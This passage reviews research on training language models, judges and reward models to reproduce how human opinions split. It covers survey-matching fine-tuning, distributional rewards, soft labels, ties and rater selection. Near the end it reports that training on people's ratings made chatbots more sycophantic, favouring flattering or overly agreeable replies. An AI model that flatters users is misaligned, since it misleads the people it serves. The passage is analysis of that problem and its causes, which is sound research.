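Suh and colleagues trained four base models on 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. Each training example named a group, such as people living in the South, and gave the share of that group that chose each answer. The test set had 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. Together, the training and test sets contain about 70,000 pairs of a group and its answers to a question.

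The largest model, Llama 3 70B, had a distance of 0.138 from the human answer distribution on OpinionQA with the best prompt and 0.094 after training. A uniform guess had a distance of 0.178, and a fresh sample drawn from the same respondents would have a distance of about 0.031. The best prompt closed 27% of the gap between a uniform guess and this sampling limit, and training closed 57%. The abstract reports that training reduced the distance by up to 46% against the baselines, but the published averages for the four models give reductions of 32% to 40% on OpinionQA.

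Training also undid much of the concentration in a post-trained model. The chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 0.308 before training, far worse than a uniform guess, and 0.109 after, almost the same as the base version. On the General Social Survey, it scored 0.148 after training, clearly worse than the base version's 0.121.

Because a model could improve on every group just by moving closer to the national average, Suh and colleagues checked whether naming the right group mattered. Groups of people with similar levels of education give similar answers. The trained model reproduced this pattern, although its training data included only two of the six education levels, while the untrained model did not. For groups missing from the training data, training closed an average of 43% of the gap between prompting and the sampling limit, compared with 47% for groups that were included. The gain was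 smallest, at 28%, for people whose race the survey records as "other", a label that gives little information about their opinions.

The gains transferred less evenly to new topics. On a survey about trust in science, training cut the distance by 54% to 67% for the three smaller models, but several of the training surveys dealt with scientists, the coronavirus or the environment. On a survey about guns, which were not the main topic of any training survey, training cut the distance by 24% to 30%.

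More training data would help, but slowly. A quarter of the training set produced 72% to 78% of the full improvement. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral 7B from 0.096 to 0.07, still more than twice the sampling limit. That much data would be about 80,000 survey questions.

### Side effects of distributional training

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a post-trained model with 1 billion parameters on 70% of the OpinionQA questions. On unseen questions, its average Wasserstein distance from the human answer distributions fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Flattening the original model's answers with a single temperature reduced the distance to 0.17. Using a separate temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but choosing those temperatures requires the human answers. The unseen questions came from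 the same surveys as the training questions, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer. In tests across topics, the benefit depended on how closely related the topics were (politics and trust in institutions, for example, are closely related).

He also trained the model on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess how 100 people answered questions such as what people read besides books. The trained model stayed coherent on other tasks but lost some creative ability. This matters little if a developer uses the model only as a judge, but a developer who also wants it to write would have to test for such losses.

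Training on a few groups can also shift the largest errors to other groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned each model on World Values Survey answers from the five simulated groups it had matched worst. Training used fewer than 1,200 pairs and took under 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The Polish model's average error fell by 16.8%, and all five target groups improved. But the groups it matched worst changed from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people. Suh and colleagues saw similar gains across all 22 groups, which they attribute to giving every group the same number of training examples.

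### Rewarding a set of answers

Reinforcement learning is harder to adapt because it normally scores one answer at a time, and a single answer can't reflect a split in opinion. Suppose 60% of people answer A and 40% answer B. If the model were rewarded for matching a randomly chosen person, answering A would earn more reward on average, so the model would learn to answer A every time.

In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the reward for each answer depend on how often the model has been giving it. The model receives a real respondent's profile and a survey question, then writes out its reasoning and answers, repeating this eight times. The training program tracks how often the model gives each answer, for each question and each group, such as Republicans. An answer's reward is the share of people in the group who gave it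 minus its share of the model's tracked answers.

Suppose 60% of Republicans chose A and 40% chose B, but the model has recently chosen A for 90% of its simulated Republicans and B for 10%. The reward for answering A is then 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30, and the reward for answering B is 0.40 − 0.10 = +0.30. Training makes B more common until the model's frequencies match the human ones and both rewards are zero. The running record of the model's answers gives new answers a weight of 20% and the old average 80%, which limits how much one unusual batch can change the rewards.

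For ordered options, the reward uses running totals, as the Wasserstein distance does. It is the sum, from the chosen option to the end of the scale, of people's running totals minus the judge's. On the invented comment, where people split 40/30/20/10 and the judge 90/8/2/0, the rewards from the mildest answer to the harshest are −0.88, −0.38, −0.10 and 0. The harshest answer gets the highest reward, although few people chose it, because the judge's ratings are too mild and that answer corrects them fastest.

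Ma and colleagues add a second, equally weighted reward for matching the individual respondent, which pulls the model back toward the majority answer. If all respondents had the same profile, and 60% chose answer A and 40% chose B, the two rewards would balance when the model chose A 70% of the time, ignoring how the training algorithm rescales rewards.

Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, was trained on 174 OpinionQA questions and tested on those questions with new respondents and on 65 new questions. The last column shows how strongly the differences between groups in the model's answers correlate with those in the human answers.

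| Method | Matches the individual, new questions | Jensen–Shannon divergence, trained questions | Jensen–Shannon divergence, new questions | Correlation of group differences, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.5% | 0.169 | 0.120 | 0.23 |
| Reward for matching the individual | 53.5% | 0.104 | 0.103 | 0.31 |
| Both rewards | 53.1% | 0.068 | 0.088 | 0.33 |
| KL loss on human shares | 45.9% | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.06 |
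| Overall shares for everyone | 51.3% | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

Adding the distributional reward lowered the divergence by 35% on the trained questions and 15% on new ones, and barely reduced accuracy. But training with the plain KL loss brought the model nearly three times closer to the human shares on new questions, so a developer who only wants to match those shares has little reason to use reinforcement learning.

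The last row is calculated without a trained model. It gives every respondent the overall human shares for the question (on the new questions, these come from the real answers) and ignores the profiles. Its divergence is tiny because most groups answer much like everyone else. A low divergence therefore does not show that a model has learned how groups differ, and in this experiment the KL-trained model mostly had not. Suh and colleagues found the opposite with a similar loss, but they used larger models and trained on about nineteen times as many questions. Ma and colleagues tested one model on one dataset, so it is too early to conclude that the loss itself is the cause.

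### Does reasoning help?

In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of a model to imitate each of 21 American voters, 18 Swiss candidates and six German parties. They first used supervised fine-tuning on example arguments, then reinforcement learning, in which each copy wrote a short argument before each answer and earned a reward if the answer matched the real one.

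Adding reinforcement learning improved on fine-tuning alone in eight of nine comparisons across three models and three countries. The best model's macro-F1, a score that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, rose from 67.6 to 70.7 on the Swiss yes-or-no questions (random guessing scores 50) and from 39.2 to 45.4 on the American ones (random guessing scores 33). The fine-tuned copies had also learned from written arguments, so the comparison mainly shows what reinforcement learning added and doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, despite the paper's title.

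These results seem to conflict with those of Ni and colleagues, who found reasoning models worse than ordinary chat models at predicting split ratings, but the tasks differ. A voter's recorded answer to a question gives the model a single correct answer to predict, as in the tasks reasoning models train on, while a split panel has no single correct answer. Ni and colleagues also found that chat models usually did better on split items when told to reason first. Reasoning can evidently help or hurt, depending on whether the model uses it to settle the question or to consider who would answer differently. The small gains under the distributional reward, where the model also reasons before answering, are consistent with this.

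In principle, a developer could train one copy of a model to imitate each person and combine the copies' answers. Berdoz and colleagues consider this too expensive for a representative sample, and their results suggest that the combined answers would vary too little. On a map of Swiss political positions, copies of right-wing candidates were to the left of the real candidates, while copies of left-wing and centrist candidates were to the right. The copies of Americans were worst at predicting neutral answers. These patterns are tentative because each copy was tested on at most 30 questions.

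### Judges trained on rating distributions

The same losses can train a judge on ratings of particular texts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained judges on pairs of sentences, news summaries and chatbot replies, each with the distribution of its human labels. Their loss combines the KL divergence with a conventional penalty on the majority label, which they include to keep training stable:

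loss = α · KL(P ‖ Q) + (1 − α) · (penalty on the majority label).

The second term moves the minimum of the loss away from the human distribution. On an item where people split 60/40, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 68/32 if α is 0.8, or 80/20 if α is 0.5. The term therefore adds stability but also builds in some overconfidence.

Chen and colleagues also adjust for small panels. If three of five raters chose A, the population might well split 70/30 or 50/50. At each step, the training program finds the distribution close to the observed one that the judge matches worst, and trains the judge on it. They report that their judges matched human distributions better than judges trained on majority labels and better than OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some of their chatbot comparisons had only one rater, though, and a single rating always gives a target of 100/0.

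A developer can get much of this benefit without retraining the judge. In *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), Lyu, Do and Pergola keep the judge's parameters fixed and train a small add-on that adjusts the judge's internal activity at one layer before it produces a rating. They compared this with methods that only adjust the judge's output probabilities, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 14 sets of human ratings. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence.

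| Method | Average of 14 sets | ChaosNLI sentence pairs | HelpSteer3 code preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified judge | 0.565 | 0.371 | 0.641 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 | 0.220 | 0.608 |
| Best output correction | 0.377 | 0.214 | 0.576 |
| Internal adjustment | 0.352 | 0.198 | 0.546 |

The best output correction achieved 88% of the average improvement. It uses only the probabilities the judge gave to each option, so much of the original error probably came from consistent biases, such as using one score too often, rather than from misreading particular texts. Every method helped much less on preferences between code responses, the task in this group most like producing preference labels. The remaining distance there was the largest of the 14, though some of it may be noise from small panels.

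Fine-tuning the judge still works best. Lyu and colleagues reproduced Chen and colleagues' method with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights and leaves the original weights fixed. This method matched people somewhat better than Lyu and colleagues' own add-on, but it trained about 88 times as many parameters. Output corrections also help less when there are many options. With 28 emotion labels, Inoshita and colleagues found that the best correction reduced three models' divergence from human raters by 12% to 14% and made a fourth model worse. The small RoBERTa model trained on the task had a divergence of 0.30, compared with 0.45 to 0.59 for the uncorrected large models.

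### Fixing the shares of views while raising reward

A chatbot has to be helpful and clear as well as varied, so its developer may want to keep training on rewards without losing minority views. After their experiments with one-sided training, Dierking and colleagues proposed stance-distribution matching. The developer specifies target shares q for the views that answers should express, and training maximizes the usual RLHF objective minus a new penalty:

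E[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base) − (1/η) · KL(p ‖ q),

where p holds the shares of the chatbot's answers that express each view, and a smaller η makes the new penalty stronger. The solution changes only how often each view appears. Among answers that express the same view, the relative probabilities are those that ordinary RLHF would produce. The shares of the views are

p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1 − a) · q(s)^a, with a = β / (β + η).

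In the earlier example, raters preferred A by 60 to 40, and RLHF with β = 10 turned an even start into 98/2. The new objective, with a target of 60/40 and η = 1, would give 68/32 instead. If the developer then raised β without limit, ordinary RLHF would approach 100/0, while the new objective would stop at about 69/31 because its new penalty does not weaken as β grows.

The practical version differs from this theory. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna identifies which prompts involve the chosen value and places each answer on a seven-point scale between the value's two sides. Answers at positions that occur less often than the target earn a bonus, and answers at positions that occur too often lose reward.

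Dierking and colleagues report two preliminary runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each, a reward model pushed the answers toward one side of one cultural value while the new penalty applied to another. The probability of the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97% in the first run and from 82% to 91% in the second. The KL divergence from the target shares fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67. The second run did worse partly because many questions involved both values, so the two goals conflicted.

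These runs show that the shares of views can move toward a target while reward training continues. They do not show that the shares match those of people, because the researchers made up the target shares and a language model measured the result. The method also pools answers across prompts, so a chatbot that took side A on every travel question and side B on every money question could meet a 50/50 target without varying its answers on either topic. Dierking and colleagues argue that pooled shares suit a deployed chatbot, whose users seldom repeat a question, but a judge that replaces a panel needs the right shares on each item.

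### Ratings, time and the choice of population

Training needs fewer ratings per item than evaluation does. If 1,000 similar comments have one rating each and 60% of those ratings are "offensive", a model that treats the comments alike minimizes total cross-entropy by giving "offensive" a 60% probability on all of them. However, a large model can memorize the ratings and assign 100% to each comment's single label. Lyu and colleagues reduce this risk for unordered labels by moving each item's observed label shares toward the training-set average, by an amount they choose using held-out ratings.

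Majority labels from small panels are a worse target because they can be wrong. In the ChaosNLI collection, 100 new votes changed the most common label on 25% of the selected items from one dataset and 32% from another. Survey results for small groups can also be unreliable. Muslims made up 0.7% of respondents in one of the Pew surveys that Suh and colleagues used. Resampling alone gives a distance of 0.089 for Muslims, compared with 0.012 for White respondents, so neither training nor testing can be very precise for Muslims.

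None of these studies tested whether a trained model stays accurate as opinion changes, which Suh and colleagues list as an open question. Twelve of the fourteen surveys in OpinionQA are older than all the surveys they used for training, and the General Social Survey questions date from 2022, within the training period. The tests therefore measured transfer to new questions but not prediction of later opinion. If a 60/40 split moves to 50/50 after training, a model that learned the old split perfectly will be off by 10 percentage points, and researchers will need a new survey to detect the error.

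The developer also has to choose whose answers to match. Ma and colleagues trained on unweighted answers, so their target was the survey's respondents rather than the American public. They matched groups defined by one trait at a time, because combinations of traits have too few respondents. A model can match all of these groups and still be wrong about the combinations. Suppose all Democratic women and Republican men say yes, all Democratic men and Republican women say no, and the four groups are the same size. Women, men, Democrats and Republicans then each split 50/50, so a model that answered 50/50 for everyone would match all four but be wrong about every combination. Wu and Bodhwani point out that finer groups are informative only when enough people in them have answered, which limits how finely a developer can match human answers.

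## What concentrated judgments do to preference labels

A preference label usually records only which reply won a comparison, so a single label cannot show that people split 60/40 between the two replies. Disagreement can appear only in the totals across many similar pairs, if the labels favor one side about as often as people do.

### From verdicts to a reward gap

Suppose a dataset contains thousands of pairs like the two replies about necklaces, each with a long list of considerations (A) and a short answer (B), and on each pair 60% of people prefer the long one. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

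P(A preferred) = σ(gap) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where gap = r(A) − r(B).

The logistic function σ equals 50% when the gap is zero and approaches 100% as the gap grows. If a share s of the labels favors A, training minimizes

loss = −s · ln σ(gap) − (1 − s) · ln(1 − σ(gap)),

which is lowest when σ(gap) = s, or equivalently when gap = ln(s / (1 − s)).

If a randomly chosen person labels each pair, about 60% of the labels favor A, and the fitted reward gap between A and B is ln(1.5), or 0.41. A sample of 1,000 labels is enough to estimate the gap to within about 0.06 (one standard error), provided the reward model treats the pairs as similar and does not memorize each label. A judge that picks A 95% of the time produces a gap of 2.94. If the judge always picks A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.049 at a gap of 3 to 0.002 at a gap of 6, so no finite gap minimizes it. The fitted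 gap then depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large rewards.

| Who labels each pair | Labels that favor A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| One random person | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority of 5 people | 68% | 0.77 |
| Majority of 25 people | 85% | 1.70 |
| Judge that picks A 95% of the time | 95% | 2.94 |
| Judge that always picks A | 100% | no finite value |

Human panels also lose the split if the developer keeps only the majority's choice, and larger panels lose more of it.

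The size of the gap matters as soon as replies differ in more than one way. Suppose people also prefer a correct reply to an incorrect one by 90 to 10, a gap of 2.20, and the rewards for length and correctness add. A reward model that matches people then scores a short correct reply 1.79 above a long incorrect one, which means 86% of people would prefer the correct one. If the labels instead come from a judge that picks the long reply 95% of the time and the correct reply 95% of the time, the two advantages cancel and the replies score the same. The judge sides with the majority on both qualities, but its labels no longer reflect that people agree much more about correctness than about length. Later training on these rewards can amplify the error.

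More labels from the same judge don't help. Asking it about each pair 100 times gives a more precise estimate of 2.94, because repetition reduces chance error but doesn't change the difference between the judge's share and the people's share.

Some judges produce less lopsided labels because they are sensitive to the order of the replies. If a judge picks whichever reply comes first on 24% to 45% of the pairs, the range of reversals that Jha found, and picks A on the rest, random ordering reduces the gap to 2.0 at the 24% rate and 1.2 at the 45% rate. Those values are closer to 0.41, but the same bias would also shrink the gap on pairs where people agree, where it should stay large.

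A panel of different judges helps if the judges divide roughly as people do. Suppose six of ten judges always choose A and the other four always choose B. If a randomly chosen judge labels each pair, the labels split 60/40 and produce the right gap, whereas the majority verdict of all ten is always A. If all ten judges share a preference for long replies, the panel is no better than a single judge in that respect.

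Real judges differ more on some tasks than on others. On 23% of the pairs that Cao and colleagues collected, at least a third of the judges with a clear verdict chose the less popular response. Judges differed far less in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), where three additional models re-annotated 2,400 responses to legal questions and only 1.2% of the resulting preference pairs changed direction. A panel probably adds little where judges apply clear criteria, and people also have less to disagree about in those cases. Neither result shows that judges divide on the same pairs as people, or in the same proportions.

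### What reward models learn from split human labels

The worked example assumes that a reward model can recognize which pairs divide people. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using the labels of individual human raters. They counted a pair as split if raters chose different winners and at least one of them had a strong preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were split. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so developers who download it are missing many of the split pairs.

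The researchers trained reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested each on 500 new pairs of replies. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, which aggregate raters' scores on a five-point scale. On average, it scored its preferred reply 1.57 points above the other when raters agreed on a winner. The gap was only 15% smaller, at 1.34 points, when raters strongly preferred different replies. It fell to 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie, so the model had learned much less about strong disagreement than about ties.

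Training Bradley–Terry models on every rater's label, rather than only the majority's, made them less confident but no better at detecting disagreement. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the average probability for the model's preferred reply fell from 79% to 67%. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a small gap between the model's scores for two replies predicted that raters were split. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that the gap is smaller for a randomly chosen split pair than for a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5.

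| Reward model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, AUROC for splits | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, AUROC for splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The Bradley–Terry formula can represent a 60/40 split, so the poor scores in the top two rows come from what the models learned. A likely reason is that real datasets mix disputes over length, format, refusals and taste, and each pair has only a few labels. People supplied all of these labels, so replacing the judge with human raters would not by itself solve the problem.

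The last two rows are the researchers' own proposals. In the mean-and-variance model, each reply's reward is a bell curve instead of a single number. The difference between two rewards is also a bell curve, and the model counts a difference within 0.5 of zero as a tie. Suppose the average difference is 0.3 in favor of A. If the standard deviation is 2, the model predicts that 46% of raters prefer A, 34% prefer B and 20% call it a tie. If the standard deviation is 0.3, it predicts 74% ties and almost nobody preferring B. A Bradley–Terry model with the same average difference would make the same prediction in both cases. The other model predicts what share of raters would give a reply each score from 1 to 5, and treats a reply as divisive when both 1 and 5 are likely.

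Both proposals do better than guessing, and the mean-and-variance model loses no accuracy. But 0.648 is a weak result, and training either model requires several human labels per pair.

### Comparing AI labels with human labels

Few studies directly compare the spread of AI and human preference labels, but *TaP* (2025) comes close. On a random sample of 300 prompts, each with two replies, human annotators agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time and models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, so two people disagreed about twice as often as two models. Agreement between people and models ranged from close to 80% to 90%, and the paper concludes that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. This agreement doesn't show that the labels capture the spread of those preferences, because a labeler that always sides with the majority will agree with most people while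 recording none of their disagreement.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared labels person by person. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots and ranked them. GPT-4o then ranked the same conversations while playing each participant, using that person's demographics and self-written values. Across all participants, the simulated rankings gave the chatbots almost the same relative strengths as the human rankings did, with a correlation of 0.99. For individuals, GPT-4o named the participant's favorite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time, so they were not perfectly consistent either. GPT-4o's accuracy did not differ significantly between controversial and other conversations.

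Position bias may partly explain the close match in the totals. GPT-4o ranked the first conversation it saw as best 34% of the time and the last one 15% of the time, while people chose them 24% and 29% of the time. The researchers randomized the order, so this bias spread wins across all four chatbots and could have made the simulated totals look more evenly divided than GPT-4o's preferences were.

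Matching overall rankings can also hide disagreement between groups of people. Jha reports that experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref ranked six chatbots in the same order, even though they often chose opposite winners on individual pairs. He estimates that with ten chatbots, switching between the two groups would change the order in 86% of rankings. Jha conjectures that such disagreement affects reward models more than rankings because reward models train on individual labels, but he tested only judges.

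Other studies examine which items and people AI labels fit worst. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that judges and reward models often match human ratings poorly on replies of similar quality that appeal to different tastes. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute three of that paper's results, but all three concern how similar models' writing is, not how models rate replies. In content moderation, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with annotators from different backgrounds. When it profiled each model using any one of three datasets, the model was closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. With a fourth dataset, the closest group varied by model.

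### Whose opinions reward models favor

A reward model can also be compared with opinion polls directly. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, paired each OpinionQA question with every possible answer, had seven public reward models score the pairs, and converted the scores into shares:

P(k) = exp(r(k)) / Σ exp(r(j)), summed over all the options j.

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. How well the shares matched people's answers overall depended mostly on the reward model, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was largely similar across models (an average rank correlation of 0.67). The shares were closest to the answers of people from the American South and people with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. Describing a target group in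 the prompt did not correct the pattern.

Low earners and moderates are among the most evenly divided groups in the Pew polls, so flat answers could explain part of this ranking, as they did for base models. Elle's results support the claim that reward models fit some groups better than others more strongly than the claim that the models share those groups' beliefs.

Averages can also make a reward model look neutral when it is not. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 27 reward models on social stereotypes. Leading models favored replies that went against stereotypes about race and religion but favored stereotypical replies about gender and profession, so their overall bias scores were near zero.

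These studies measured finished reward models and did not trace the biases to a judge's labels. None of them trained one reward model on a judge's labels and another on random human labels for the same split pairs. The gap of 2.94 is therefore a prediction of the Bradley–Terry formula, but there is experimental evidence that judges pick firm winners on split pairs and that reward models trained on human labels miss most splits. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that majority labels made a small hate-speech classifier overconfident on disputed posts, and it only hypothesizes that the same happens with reward models.

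### Storing a share instead of a winner

The cheapest remedy is to ask the judge what percentage of people would prefer A and store the answer as a soft label. An answer of 60% enters the loss as s = 0.6, so one pair carries information that would otherwise take many A-or-B labels. The developer pays for a longer reply from the judge and for a sample of human answers to check the judge's estimates against.

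The judge's percentages are often wrong. On badly split pairs of chatbot replies, chat models that reasoned first missed the human share by about 20 points. If 60% of people prefer A, the correct gap is 0.41. A forecast of 80% gives 1.39, and a forecast of 40% gives −0.41, which favors the wrong reply, but both are closer to the correct gap than the judge's 2.94. Written percentages can do harm on pairs where people agree. If 95% of people prefer A but the judge writes 80%, the gap drops from 2.94 to 1.39, and the reward model learns a clear preference too weakly. This is a realistic risk because written percentages tend to be too even. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes that researchers know little about how stable such distributions are, so a developer should also repeat some of the requests.

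Even the exact share of people who prefer each reply does not show whether the losing reply was acceptable. Most people who prefer the short necklace reply might also be happy with the long one. Finding out requires asking separately whether each reply is acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that training meant to respect diversity can still select one answer and drop acceptable alternatives.

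### Allowing ties

Letting the judge declare a tie is easy, but a tie is a poor record of how people split. If training counts a tie as half a win for each side, calling every pair in the example a tie gives a gap of 0. That error is small when people split 60/40, but the correct gap for an 80/20 split is 1.39, so a tie fails to record a clear majority. Judges also seldom use ties this way, since they name a winner about as often when people split as when people agree.

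In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare 28 chatbots in pairs. Participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner and in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety, probably because many ordinary conversations give people no reason to think one chatbot is safer than another. The study used an extension of Bradley–Terry that keeps this information by treating a tie as a third outcome. Discarding ties would slightly reduce the influence of older people, because those over 55 declared ties 12.5% of the time and those under 35 only 9.7%.

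### Sending likely splits to people

Another option is to have the judge label the easy pairs and people label the rest. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024), from the group that built MultiPref, proposes a program that learns which pairs to send to people. If the goal is to preserve disagreement, the difficulty is finding the pairs on which people disagree.

The best detector of split pairs that Zhang and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.648. Assuming that its scores for split and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a developer who sent the highest-scoring 30% of pairs to people would catch a little under half of the strongly split ones, compared with 30% under random selection. The judge's stated confidence is no substitute, because in Lail's dice experiment, escalating the items with the lowest confidence did no better than choosing at random. Disagreement among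 several judges is more promising, because in political science labeling it was higher on texts that people disagreed about, but using several judges multiplies the cost of every label.

Replacing some of the judge's labels with human ones also corrects the gap slowly. If random people label 30% of the pairs in the example and the judge labels the rest, 84.5% of all the labels favor A and the gap is 1.70. With half the labels from people, it is still 1.24. The developer would do better to estimate the split from a smaller number of human labels and apply that estimate to every similar pair. Two hundred random human labels would give a gap of 0.41 with a standard error of 0.14. However, someone has to decide which pairs are similar enough to share an estimate.

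### Collecting ratings from varied populations

Labels from randomly chosen people preserve the split of opinion only within the group the developer draws from. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who rated replies from 21 language models in 8,011 conversations, many on values or controversial subjects. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, which comes to about £15,750 in pay, or 23 pence for each of the 68,371 rated replies. A model judge is far cheaper, but human labels are not prohibitively expensive for a dataset of this size.

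To test how the choice of raters affects other people, the researchers repeatedly drew small groups, used each group's ratings to select one chatbot, and measured how well that chatbot suited the whole population. Chatbots chosen by groups of 100 white Americans suited Americans in general at least as well as those chosen by representative groups of 100, but suited non-white Americans less well. Even the most popular chatbot in the American sample was the favorite only 45% of the time when people saw it beside three others.

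PRISM cannot show how people split on a particular pair because, as Jha points out, no two participants rated the same item. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer dataset, Community Alignment, that partly fills this gap. It has 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and at least ten people rated the same replies for more than 2,500 of its prompts.

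The same paper identifies a problem that no choice of raters can fix. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith and others want a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, the label records a preference about something else, such as length, and the disagreement over faith never enters the data. The researchers sampled sets of four replies from each of 21 models and found that, on average, only 15% of the sets for the relevant prompts included a reply expressing traditional values. When they instead asked a model to write four replies representing diverse values in a single response, the figure rose to 60%. Models trained on replies generated this way also learned people's differing values much better than models trained on the original PRISM replies. This remedy requires only one sentence in a prompt. However,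 a language model decided which values each reply expressed, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels only 80% to 91% of the time.

Training a chatbot on pooled labels from people who disagree can still make its replies more popular with them. In the PRISM-X experiment, returning participants chose the first reply of a model trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings 28.5% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the model before that training. A version adapted to each participant was chosen 31.8% of the time, so most of the gain came without personalization. However, much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for its longer replies.

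### When labels should not mirror opinion

Sometimes the split among raters is the wrong target. If 60% of people prefer a confident reply because they missed an error in it, a faithful 60/40 label trains the reward model to favor the error. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) accounts for such mistakes by assuming that every pair has one true preference, estimating how reliably each annotator reports it, and giving more weight to reliable annotators. Suppose each annotator is right 80% of the time, there are no ties, and A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. Six votes for A and four for B then make it 94% likely that A is better. This calculation makes sense when the question is which reply solves an equation, but on the necklace replies it turns a real 60/40 division of taste into near certainty that one reply is better.

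People can also prefer things that are bad for them. In the PRISM-X experiment, participants gave higher ratings to replies that flattered them or agreed too readily, even after the researchers accounted for length, and training on people's ratings made the models more sycophantic. Even perfectly representative labels would pass this preference on to the reward model. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues note that people's preferences can also conflict with the interests of others, and they recommend showing where individuals disagree before anyone decides how to combine their preferences.

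A safety rule may deliberately let a minority decide. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses whenever anyone thinks complying is unsafe. If one of four raters objects to a reply, a label that mirrors opinion favors refusal 25% of the time, while the rule requires it every time. An unlimited reward gap would then be intended. Other uses need a single decision, and Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences into one can be useful when a system must act.

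These are good reasons for firm labels, but they don't justify just any firm labels a judge produces. Cao and colleagues tested judges that weigh the same qualities differently. On average, the judges matched the reference labels of 17 datasets 66.5% of the time. When the researchers kept each judge's comparisons of the individual qualities but fitted new weights to the reference labels, agreement rose to 72.0%. On three datasets they examined more closely, most of the improvement came from the first 128 to 256 labels. A developer who wants to enforce a particular standard therefore still needs people to label a few hundred examples by that standard.
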